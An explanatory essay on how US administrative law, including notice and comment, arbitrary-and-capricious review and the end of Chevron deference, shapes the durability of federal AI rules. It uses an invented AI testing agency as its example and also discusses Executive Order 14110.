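# Administrative procedure litigation and the survival of AI rules in the United States

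## How federal agencies make rules and how courts undo them

Administrative law governs what government agencies may do, the steps they must follow, and who can take them to court. The main federal statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946, after the New Deal had greatly enlarged the federal government. The APA covers agency actions as different as limiting factory smoke, ending an immigration program and requiring a safety test for an AI model. Most federal measures on AI have come from the President and the agencies rather than Congress, so how long they last depends heavily on administrative law. A judge with no opinion about AI can cancel an AI rule because the agency skipped a step, lacked the authority or explained its decision badly.

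The following example applies real law to an invented agency, statute and rule. Suppose Congress has created an Office of Model Testing and given it power to set "reasonable safety standards" for the most capable AI models. The Office wants to require developers to test each such model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Developers could comply by hiring an outside laboratory or by running the tests in-house and filing the results.

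### Six legal forms, from hardest to easiest to undo

The Office could not have begun without authority from Congress. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power. An agency with that power can choose among several instruments, and the President has one more.

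| Form | Who makes it | Who can cancel it, apart from a court | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Congress, by another statute | Months at best, often never |
| Rule after notice and comment | An agency, within its statutory power | The agency, by the same process; Congress, by joint resolution | Often a year or more for the agency, weeks for Congress |
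| Interim final rule | An agency that claims an exception from prior comment | The agency or Congress, as above | Sometimes faster, if the agency can claim an exception again |
| Guidance or policy statement | An agency | The agency | A day |
| Executive order | The President | The President or any successor | A day |
| Letter to one company | An official with power, or influence, over the company | The same official or a superior | A day |

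The ranking reflects how much work each type of action takes to cancel, which has little to do with the seniority of its author. An executive order carries the President's signature, but the next President can revoke it on the first day in office without taking public comments. The APA's procedures do not apply, because the Supreme Court has held that the President is not an "agency" under the act. Executive orders mostly instruct agencies, and they can bind a private company only where the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power.

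An agency is still subject to the APA when it carries out a presidential order. In December 2025, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected agencies' orders pausing all federal authorizations for wind energy (Hart-Curran and Kranz 2026, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*). The agencies said they had acted because the President directed the pause, and the court found that explanation insufficient.

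Agencies issue guidance to explain how they read the law or plan to use their discretion. Guidance cannot create a new duty, so if the Office published a page recommending tests for biological risk, a developer could ignore it without breaking the law. A letter is harder to classify because its legal force depends on whether a statute gives the Office power over the developer. If one does, the letter can be a binding order, and the APA treats orders as agency action, along with rules, licenses and sanctions. Otherwise the letter is a request, which the company may follow to stay on good terms with the government.

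### Notice and comment, step by step

The Office chooses a full rule, so it must follow the process in section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a one-page section that appears in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*.

1. The Office publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the proceeding, the legal authority for the rule, and either its terms or a description of the issues.
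2. Anyone may send in comments. Say that a biosecurity group writes that developers will design easy in-house tests for themselves, and a startup writes that the country has too few outside laboratories, so that a small company could wait six months for a slot.
3. The Office considers the comments and answers the significant ones. This is laborious, and a mistake here can be fatal. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to answer one particular comment adequately.
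4. The Office publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose (in practice often hundreds of pages, because of step 3). The final text may differ from the proposal, but only so far as a reader of the proposal could have seen coming. Courts call this the logical outgrowth test. A shorter deadline for filing results would probably pass. A new licensing scheme for data centers would not, and the Office would have to start again.
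5. At least 30 days go by before the rule takes effect.

Section 553 also lets an agency skip these steps for rules about military and foreign affairs functions, agency management and personnel, and public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. The government therefore has more procedural freedom when it sets terms for the AI it buys than when it regulates the AI that companies sell to everyone else. Section 553 also requires no prior comment for interpretive rules (which explain what existing law means), general statements of policy or rules of internal procedure. Congress can exempt a whole program if it does so expressly in a statute (Congressional Research Service, 2016), as it did for most export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

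The last exception, good cause, is available to any agency on any subject. An agency may skip notice and comment when it finds, and briefly explains in the rule, that the process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." Courts have treated this as an emergency procedure. The attorney general's 1947 manual gives the example of an accident investigation showing that an air safety rule must change immediately. The Office might have a comparable case if it learned that models already on sale were producing working instructions for making a pathogen. Its case would be weak if its only reason was that the comment process is slow.

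Judges have generally enforced the limits of the other exceptions too. In 2026 a federal district court in Washington rejected the Justice Department's claim that new procedures for immigration appeals fell under the foreign affairs exception. The court noted that practically any immigration rule would qualify under the government's theory. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that the court canceled the parts of the rule that fell outside a valid exception and that the government has appealed. An agency would face the same objection if it claimed that all AI regulation is a foreign affairs matter because AI affects competition with China.

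An agency that invokes good cause often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to comment afterwards. One study that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite found that agencies never finalized about 60% of the interim final rules published since the early 1990s. If an agency does finalize the rule, it may face no penalty for having skipped comments before the interim one. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed a challenge to an interim EPA rule because the agency had since taken comments and issued a final rule. The interim rule had already postponed the deadlines, as EPA wanted, but the court wrote that it "could provide no meaningful relief" even if EPA had lacked good cause.

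### What a challenger must show

Once the testing rule is final, a developer that wants a court to strike it down must first show standing, meaning that the rule causes it a concrete injury that a court order would probably cure. A company that has to pay for tests can easily show this. A citizen who fears engineered pandemics and thinks the rule too weak probably cannot, because an interest in good government that everyone shares is not enough. The law of standing therefore makes it easier to sue to attack a safety rule than to defend one, though some defenders with money at stake do sue. The best-known challenge to the repeal of a safety rule, described below, came from car insurers.

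A plaintiff usually has six years to challenge a rule, and since *Corner Post* (2024) that period starts when the rule injures the plaintiff, even if the agency issued it long before. An AI company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a testing rule from 2027, unless Congress had set a shorter and firmer deadline in the statute.

The developer must also challenge a final agency action, which is one that completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or carries legal consequences. A proposed rule fails the first condition. Guidance often fails the second, so a company may feel strong pressure to comply with a document that no court will review.

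Courts cannot review some agency decisions, even final ones, because the statute gives a judge no standard to apply. The usual example is a decision not to enforce. A later head of the Office could leave the testing rule in place and pursue nobody for breaking it. Courts presume that they cannot review such a choice, though a plaintiff can rebut the presumption if the statute contains guidelines for enforcement. A government could therefore get the effect of repeal without the work of repealing the rule, but companies would face the risk that a later government starts enforcing it again.

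If the case goes ahead, the court turns to section 706, which the U.S. Code prints in *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. It must set aside agency action on any of these grounds:

- The action is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law."
- It violates the Constitution.
- It exceeds the agency's statutory power.
- The agency did not follow the required procedure.
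- The action lacks substantial evidence, in cases that the agency decides on a formal hearing record.
- The facts do not support it, in the rare cases where the court itself tries the facts afresh.

The last two seldom matter for an ordinary rule, but the developer could argue all the others. It would probably argue first that the agency exceeded its power, because "reasonable safety standards" covers only standards for models already on the market, not tests before release. Since 2024, judges have decided such questions themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. The developer might also argue that requiring it to file test results compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that the published notice did not fairly describe the rule.

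A court can set aside a rule as arbitrary and capricious even if the agency had the power to issue it and followed the required steps. The court asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. An agency fails this test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The judge may not choose the better policy, and neither the judge nor the agency's lawyers may save a badly explained rule by supplying a better reason once the suit has begun. Section 706 also requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error," so a harmless mistake should not invalidate a rule.

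Under section 705, a court may postpone a rule's effective date while a case is pending, to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury. Suppose the testing rule takes effect and the court then finds that the Office never answered the startup's comment about the shortage of laboratories. The usual remedy is vacatur, an order that cancels the rule. The duty to test ends, and the Office must issue a new rule if it still wants one.

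The court might instead order remand without vacatur, which leaves the rule in force while the Office writes the missing answer. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of these cases, decides whether to cancel a rule by considering how serious the defect is and how much disruption canceling it would cause. For a safety rule, that decision can matter more than the finding of error, because it determines whether testing ends or continues with little interruption. An injunction orders particular officials to do something or to stop, for example to stop enforcing the rule against the company that sued, and an official who disobeys risks contempt. The APA does not provide money damages, so a company cannot recover the cost of tests it ran under an unlawful rule.

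### Repealing a rule takes reasons too

Suppose the Office repairs the rule, and two years later a new President appoints a new head who dislikes it. To repeal the rule, the Office must go through notice and comment again and survive another round of arbitrary-and-capricious review. The leading case on how courts review repeals concerns seat belts.

In 1977 the Department of Transportation required new cars to protect people in a crash without any effort on their part, with either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. It expected manufacturers to install airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 they were clearly going to install automatic belts in about 99%, mostly belts that a driver could detach and leave detached. The department's safety agency, by then under a new administration, concluded that the requirement might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion, and repealed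 it.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which the agency still regarded as effective. "Not one sentence" of the agency's explanation discussed that option. The Court also rejected the carmakers' argument that it should judge a repeal as leniently as a refusal to make a rule, because a repeal reverses the agency's own earlier judgment about how to carry out the statute.

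The testing rule has the same structure. Suppose the new head finds that nearly all developers chose in-house tests, and that these tests catch very little. That would be a good reason to strike the in-house option, but it would not by itself justify dropping the outside laboratories. A repeal notice that never mentioned the laboratories would probably fail in court.

*State Farm* leaves room for politics. All nine justices faulted the agency for ignoring airbags, but four of them, led by Justice Rehnquist, thought it had adequately explained its decision on detachable belts. Rehnquist added that when voters change the administration, that is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules. People who want regulation to follow elections can cite that statement.

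The Supreme Court later moved partly toward Rehnquist's view. For decades the Federal Communications Commission had generally tolerated a single, unrepeated swear word on television. It ended that policy in 2004 and later found two Fox broadcasts indecent. An appeals court required the commission to show why its old reasons no longer held and why the new policy served the statute at least as well. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected that requirement by five votes to four. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position, that the statute permits the new policy, and that there are good reasons for it. The agency does not have to convince a court that those reasons are better than the old ones.

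The Court in *Fox* said an agency must explain a change of policy more fully when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or when people have come to rely seriously on the old policy. Both conditions depend partly on how the agency wrote the original rule. If the Office recorded in 2027 that testing had exposed dangerous abilities in four models, a successor who calls the tests useless has to account for those four models. If laboratories have hired biologists and signed long contracts because of the rule, the successor has to weigh that too. A successor has much less to explain when reversing a rule that rests on little more than a policy preference.

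Courts can apply this kind of review even to a memorandum, so the "a day" entries in the table need qualification. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security announced Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) by memorandum. The program let some immigrants who had arrived as children apply for a renewable two-year postponement of deportation, with eligibility for work permits and certain federal benefits. About 700,000 people took part. In September 2017 the attorney general advised that DACA was unlawful, and the next day the department's acting secretary, Elaine Duke, decided to end it.

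In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Acting Secretary Elaine Duke had acted arbitrarily in ending DACA, a program that postponed the deportation of some people brought to the United States as children and made them eligible for work permits and other benefits. The legal objection to the program concerned the benefits, but Duke had not considered ending those while still postponing deportations. The Court had found a similar omission in *State Farm* (1983), where an agency repealed a car safety rule without considering whether to require airbags. Duke had also not considered how much people had come to rely on DACA. Her successor offered further reasons nine months later, but the Court refused to consider them because the department had to either defend its original reasons or make a new decision. The Court did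 not dispute that the department could end DACA.

Not every withdrawn web page can lead to a lawsuit. The decision in *Regents* depended on the program having given identifiable people something they could lose. If the Office had promised faster government contracts to developers who tested their models, ending the scheme might require the same care, but withdrawing a bare recommendation to test probably would not.

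The courts in all of these cases assumed that the stated reason was the real one. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. He overruled the unanimous advice of the Census Bureau's experts, as NWPB reported in *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five Supreme Court justices found his explanation contrived. Ross had the legal power to ask the question, but the case had to go back to his department because, according to SCOTUSblog's summary in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the evidence "tells a story that does not match" the explanation.

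The department was free to try again with an honest reason, but it had told the justices that it needed to settle the form by the end of that month, as SCOTUSblog noted on the day of the ruling. The census went out without the question. Courts rarely make findings of this sort, since they normally judge an agency on its written record and do not examine officials about their motives. If the Office repealed the testing rule as a favor to one developer but wrote a competent notice about laboratory costs, the repeal would have a fair chance of surviving in court.

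### Cancellation by Congress, and the displacement of state law

Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), agencies must send their rules to Congress, which can cancel one by joint resolution without giving reasons. A simple majority in each house is enough, so a Senate minority cannot block the vote by filibuster, and the President must sign the resolution (or Congress must override a veto). The agency may not then issue a rule in substantially the same form unless a new statute authorizes it. Rules from the last months of an outgoing administration have been most at risk, because Congress normally has about 60 legislative days to act and the outgoing President would veto a resolution passed before leaving office. Until 2017 Congress had canceled only one rule this way, but it canceled 16 that year and another three in 2021. In 2025 it also canceled some actions that were years old, including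 some that its own watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, had found to be outside the CRA. Hart-Curran and Kranz see few judicial limits on this practice, because the CRA bars most lawsuits over its use. The Office can reduce the risk to its testing rule by finishing it early in a presidential term.

Valid federal law is supreme under the Constitution, so it can also displace conflicting state law. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or courts can infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the federal one, or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room. An agency rule can preempt state law as a statute can if the agency acts within the power Congress gave it, but an executive order or policy statement without such power cannot. Suppose California required outside laboratories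 to test every model, while the federal rule allowed in-house tests. A developer could comply with both by hiring a laboratory, so California's law would probably stand unless Congress had meant to guarantee developers the choice. If a court vacated the federal rule, any preemption based only on that rule would also end.

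## How the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies

In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the rule since 1984 that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Two years earlier, the Court had said that agencies need especially clear authority from Congress for the biggest decisions. Three days after ending deference, it gave companies more time to sue agencies. These rulings matter for AI because most federal AI rules rest on statutes that Congress wrote before modern AI existed.

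### The Chevron test

The old practice of deferring to agencies is named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about factory pollution. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of emissions but left unclear whether a factory with ten smokestacks was one source or ten. In 1981 the EPA decided that a state could treat the whole plant as one source. A company could then add a polluting unit without a new permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. An environmental group sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading by applying a two-step test.

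1. The court used the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, that answer controlled.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's reading if it was "permissible," even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

The Court later justified this deference by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency will run, it wants the agency to resolve it. An agency could change its reading and still receive deference. After *Brand X*, a 2005 case about broadband, it could even adopt a reading that contradicted an earlier court decision, unless that decision had held that the statute was unambiguous.

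More than 18,000 court decisions cite *Chevron*, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025). The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, but lower courts still had to apply the test.

### What Loper Bright changed

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the government observers they had to carry on some trips. Two appeals courts had upheld the rule by applying *Chevron*. The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to overrule or clarify *Chevron*. It overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in an opinion Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six justices.

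Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." The section sets lenient tests for an agency's policy choices and some of its factual findings, but not for its reading of the law. Roberts concluded that Congress meant judges to answer legal questions for themselves. He also rejected the presumption behind *Chevron*. He wrote that many ambiguities are accidental, and that judges routinely resolve them in cases that involve no agency by looking for the best reading rather than a merely permissible one.

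The government had argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges, that deference keeps federal law uniform, and that filling gaps in statutes is a policy choice. The Court answered that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without being bound by its conclusions. It doubted that *Chevron* had produced much uniformity, and it saw no reason to think Congress would prefer a uniform reading to a correct one. It also denied that interpretation becomes policymaking whenever an agency is involved.

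Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, had used AI as an example at oral argument. Roll Call reported her saying that Congress "can hardly see a week in the future with respect to this subject" and might prefer that agencies answer the questions it could not foresee. A month before the ruling, Bullock (2024) predicted in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* that ending deference would dramatically affect agencies' power to regulate in several important areas. The disagreement between Kagan and Roberts is hard to settle from any one statute. If Congress never considered a technology, Kagan's approach lets an agency apply the old wording to it, while Roberts's has a judge determine what that wording already meant.

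Although *Chevron* is overruled, an agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a court under the standard from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). A judge gives the agency's view more weight if the agency considered the matter thoroughly, reasoned well and has been consistent. A view that dates from about the time of the statute also counts for more. This puts AI rules at a disadvantage, because an agency's first reading of a 1991 statute as applied to a 2024 technology necessarily comes long after the statute was passed.

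Congress can also let an agency decide what a term in a statute means. One of the Court's examples was a nuclear safety statute that requires companies to report certain defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate." The Commission decides what counts as a hazard, and a court checks that the agency stayed within its power and reasoned properly. Congress can give an agency looser discretion with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable."

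The invented Office of Model Testing would probably have room to choose among tests under its power to set "reasonable safety standards." But the court would decide for itself whether those standards can apply before a model goes on sale. If it agreed with the developer that they cannot, the Office could lose the whole rule. If Congress had written "safety standards, including tests before release, as defined by the Office," the developer would have little basis for its objection.

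The Court left in place the lenient review of agencies' policy choices and factual findings. If the Office finds that a certain model gives useful help to people trying to make bioweapons, a judge may not simply substitute a different view of the evidence. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also remain good law, including the ruling on the bubble in *Chevron* itself.

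### Major questions need clear authority

*Loper Bright* applies to both small and large questions. For the largest, the Court had already developed an additional test, the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political significance. The Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction," and in 2015 the agency had read this to include shifting the country's electricity generation away from coal. The justices held, six to three, that those words were too vague to support so large a change.

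In a close case, an agency wins under *Loper Bright* if its reading of the statute is the best one, even by a little, but it can lose under the major questions doctrine even though its reading fits the words, because they do not clearly grant so large a power. The Court used similar reasoning to block a vaccine-or-test rule for 84 million workers in 2022 and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt in 2023.

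The doctrine's current strength is less certain than its past victories suggest. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court considered tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This 1977 statute lets the President "regulate" imports, among other things, to deal with a foreign threat in a declared emergency. Six justices held that it does not authorize tariffs. The statute lists many powers but never mentions duties, and the government could not name any statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax.

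Only three of the six, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply fractured on the point. The ruling on tariffs is still binding, but Roberts's discussion of major questions isn't, because it lacked the support of a majority of the Court.

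Roberts used that part of his opinion to reject exceptions for emergency statutes and for foreign affairs. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined, supported an exception for foreign affairs. A President who restricted AI models under an emergency or national security statute would therefore face a divided Court. In the tariff case, three justices refused to make an exception, three favored one, and three reached their decision without the doctrine. Even Roberts tied his reasoning closely to the tariff power, which the Constitution gives to Congress alone.

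Whether an AI rule raises a major question at all depends on what it does. In the tariff case, Roberts looked at the breadth of the claimed power, its economic and political significance, and the fact that no President had used the statute in that way before. A federal license for every advanced AI model, resting on a general statute from the 1970s, would be an obvious target. A duty to report the results of a few tests would be a much weaker one. (For the invented Office, the size of the rule might matter less, since Congress created it specifically to set safety standards for AI models.)

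### Old rules, new plaintiffs

*Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, decided on July 1, 2024, held that the six-year period for suing over a rule starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff. The plaintiff was a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 and objected to a 2011 rule on debit card fees. Under the government's view of the deadline, the truck stop's time to sue had run out before it opened.

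Together with *Loper Bright*, this makes older rules easier to challenge, because a new company can bring a suit that nobody brought when the rule was issued, and the judge will read the statute without deferring to the agency. The risk is smaller if a court has already upheld the rule, because that decision still counts as precedent. It is largest for rules that everyone once accepted, since no court may ever have considered their legal basis.

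### Is an AI-generated voice "artificial"?

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bars most calls to homes that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to receive them, and it has a similar ban for mobile phones. Congress did not define "artificial." In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, urging them to skip the state's primary. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a declaratory ruling that the 1991 ban covers AI-generated voices. Its main reason was that these voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them."

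Suppose a telemarketer uses an AI agent that converses in a synthetic voice, and someone who never agreed to the call sues. The telemarketer argues that Congress in 1991 was worried about machines that play a message, and that software that listens and answers is more like a live caller.

Under *Chevron* this argument would almost certainly have failed. A judge might have found that "artificial" plainly covers a voice no human is producing, and ruled for the FCC at step one. If the judge had found the word ambiguous, the FCC would have won at step two, because its reading is at least permissible. In much of the country the judge would not have reached *Chevron*. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) reports that seven federal appeals courts had held that district courts must follow the FCC's orders on this statute.

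After *Loper Bright*, the judge must decide what "artificial voice" meant in 1991. The FCC still has the better case because its reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word. In 2023 a federal appeals court remarked in passing that an artificial voice includes one "originated by artificial intelligence." The FCC can also cite its consistency, since in 2020 it refused to exempt calls in which a live agent chooses which recorded clips to play. But the AI ruling came 33 years after the statute, and its legal analysis is only a few paragraphs long. No commenter opposed the FCC's conclusions, so the agency never had to answer the best argument against them.

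Software that changes a call center worker's accent during a call would be a harder case, because a person is speaking but the listener hears a sound that a computer made. Under *Chevron*, the FCC could have settled the matter with another ruling, but now a judge may disagree with the agency's view. The FCC would have a stronger legal position if it wanted to permit some of these calls, because the statute expressly lets it create certain exemptions. If it stayed within those limits, it would not need to persuade anyone that the voice is natural.

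### Agency readings in private lawsuits

The FCC's ruling lost more of its force in June 2025 because of a case about junk faxes. McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates had sued McKesson, a health care company, over unsolicited advertisements that McLaughlin and others received, some on fax machines and some through online fax services. During the case, the FCC ruled that the statute covers only traditional fax machines. The district judge felt bound by that ruling and removed the online recipients from the class action. Nobody had challenged the ruling in an appeals court within the 60 days allowed by the Hobbs Act, which governs challenges to many FCC orders.

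In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the district judge should have interpreted the statute independently, giving the FCC's view "appropriate respect." The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case explains the default rule in Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion. Unless Congress has expressly barred it, a party to an enforcement case may argue that the agency misread the statute, even after the 60-day deadline for challenging the agency directly. One reason was fairness to businesses that did not exist during those 60 days.

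Kagan objected in dissent that Congress had given the appeals courts the exclusive power to "determine the validity" of FCC orders. She argued that a district judge who decides that an order is legally wrong has determined its validity. The majority answered that the judge has only decided the case at hand, and the order stays in force. The comment points out that this answer would have been hard to defend under *Chevron*, because a court could then reject an agency's reading only by finding it unreasonable or contrary to the statute.

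The telemarketer can therefore contest the FCC's reading on AI voices in every suit it faces. One district judge could accept the reading and another could reject it, while the FCC's ruling remains in place. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) adds that a party in such a case may challenge the agency's order as arbitrary and capricious. So a short deadline for lawsuits protects an AI rule less than its drafters might expect. To prevent later challenges, Congress has to bar them expressly, as it did in the Clean Air Act.

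### What happened in the lower courts

The best early evidence on the effects of *Loper Bright* comes from a study by Craig, a law professor at the University of Kansas. She examined decisions that cited the case in its first six months, from June 28 to December 27, 2024. Her dataset contains all such decisions by state courts (28), the Supreme Court (10) and federal appeals courts (111), plus 121 federal district court decisions that discussed the case seriously. She left out about 150 others that mentioned it only briefly.

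Courts fully upheld new rules in six of 37 decisions and ruled against them in the other 31 (83.8%). Of those 31 decisions, 16 put a rule on hold with an injunction or a stay, 13 canceled all or part of one, and two sent a rule back for more work. But agencies won 71% of the time when they had issued an order in a particular case, such as a permit or a penalty. Courts upheld 54 of those orders and found 22 at least partly invalid. The government won 62.8% of civil cases overall.

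The 83.8% figure does not show how much *Loper Bright* changed, because Craig did not compare it with the results of similar cases under *Chevron*. She thinks courts would probably have struck down many of these rules anyway. Several decisions concerned the same Education Department rule on sex discrimination, so the 31 losses do not represent 31 separate rules. Challengers also choose which rules to attack and, within limits, where to sue. The gap between rules and orders is more informative, though part of it must come from differences in the kinds of cases. Craig suggests that an order usually reflects the routine administration of a statute, while a new rule is more likely to apply the statute in a new way.

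Her cases also show that judges looking for the single best reading of a statute can still disagree. After *Loper Bright*, two federal courts split over the Federal Trade Commission's ban on most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival company. In July 2024 a court in Pennsylvania refused to block the ban. Four weeks later a court in Texas set it aside, holding that the commission lacked the power to issue it.

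### How exposed are AI rules?

People who want agencies to regulate AI have reason to worry about these results. An AI rule under an old statute would be new and would apply the statute in a way it has not been applied before, and that kind of rule did worst in Craig's data. She warns that if courts keep favoring the old over the new, agencies' ability to use old statutes for new problems "may all but disappear." When the Court overturned *Chevron*, FedScoop wrote that companies had gained another way to challenge AI regulation and that judges might lack the expertise to evaluate the technology. The same results are good news for people who want fewer rules or who think that only Congress should make decisions of this size.

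But much of what the government does about AI never depended on *Chevron*. FedScoop also reported that most major parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI seemed unlikely to be affected. For instance, orders to agencies about their own use of AI do not require a court to accept a creative reading of a regulatory statute. Agencies that do rely on old statutes have also continued to win some important cases. In December 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to revoke a Chinese telecom company's authority to operate in the United States on national security grounds. The statute did not mention revocation, but the court concluded that the power to grant authority implied the power to revoke it. Several district courts have also kept following the FCC's long-standing view that a mobile phone can count as a residential phone under the robocall statute.

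Both sides seem right about different rules. An agency that applies a plain word such as "artificial" to a new machine, or uses a power that Congress expressly gave it, can still expect to win. If an agency builds a licensing system out of a general phrase in an old statute, that system is much more vulnerable in court than it would have been in 2010. It would probably have been vulnerable by 2022 even without *Loper Bright*.

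### The ruling binds deregulators too

*Chevron* began as a victory for deregulation. The Reagan administration's bubble rule loosened requirements for factories, and the environmental group lost because the Court deferred to the EPA. An agency that wants to relax a rule today by reinterpreting its statute no longer gets that deference. In the fax case, the judge no longer had to follow the FCC's narrow, business-friendly reading. If a future FCC announced that AI voices are not "artificial," people who received the calls could still sue and ask a judge to disagree.

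Courts also interpret the statute for themselves when an agency repeals a rule. Suppose a new head of the Office of Model Testing abolishes the testing rule solely because he or she believes the statute never allowed tests before release. If a court found that the statute did allow them, the repeal would fail for lack of a valid reason. The second Trump administration has nevertheless cited *Loper Bright* as a ground for repealing existing rules. An agency that claims the power to override state AI laws must also convince a judge that its statute grants that power.

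A court ruling on what a statute means can also stop each new administration from reinterpreting it. The FCC repeatedly reversed its position on whether broadband is a telecommunications service, which it can regulate heavily, or an information service, which it can regulate only lightly. Under *Chevron*, courts upheld both classifications. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that broadband is an information service under the best reading of the statute, and struck down the Biden-era FCC's net neutrality rules. A later commission cannot bring those rules back just by declaring the statute ambiguous.

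A safety rule could benefit in the same way. If a court held that the best reading of a statute requires testing before release, no later agency head could drop the requirement by reinterpreting the statute. An express grant of discretion makes a rule easier to defend in court, but it leaves the next agency head free to use that discretion differently, as long as they give good reasons for the change.

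## Federal AI measures of 2023 and 2024, and what the change of president did to them

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry out parts of the order but never finalized them. The health department finished a rule on AI tools a year before the change of president. That rule was still in force in early December 2026, but a repeal will end its AI requirements on December 28. The Biden administration issued all four measures within about a year, but they took different legal forms.

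### What the executive order required

The order's reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models." It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The text in the *Federal Register* (2023) gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make biological or similar weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

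It is hard to apply that definition to a model that nobody has trained yet. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order therefore used computing power as the test:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

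A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum speed would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the general threshold for models. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so the training run would take longer.

Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and how they protected the training and the weights from theft and attack. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. But a developer did not need permission to train or release a model, even one that did badly in the tests. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that the duties might not affect most AI systems.

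Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Cold War-era law, for the authority to impose these duties on private companies. One section of the act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." The phrase "or otherwise" let Commerce start without writing a rule. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

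Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He did not have to explain how the government would learn about dangerous models in the future. Because no regulation yet required developers to file regular reports, the revocation left them with no ongoing duty to do so.

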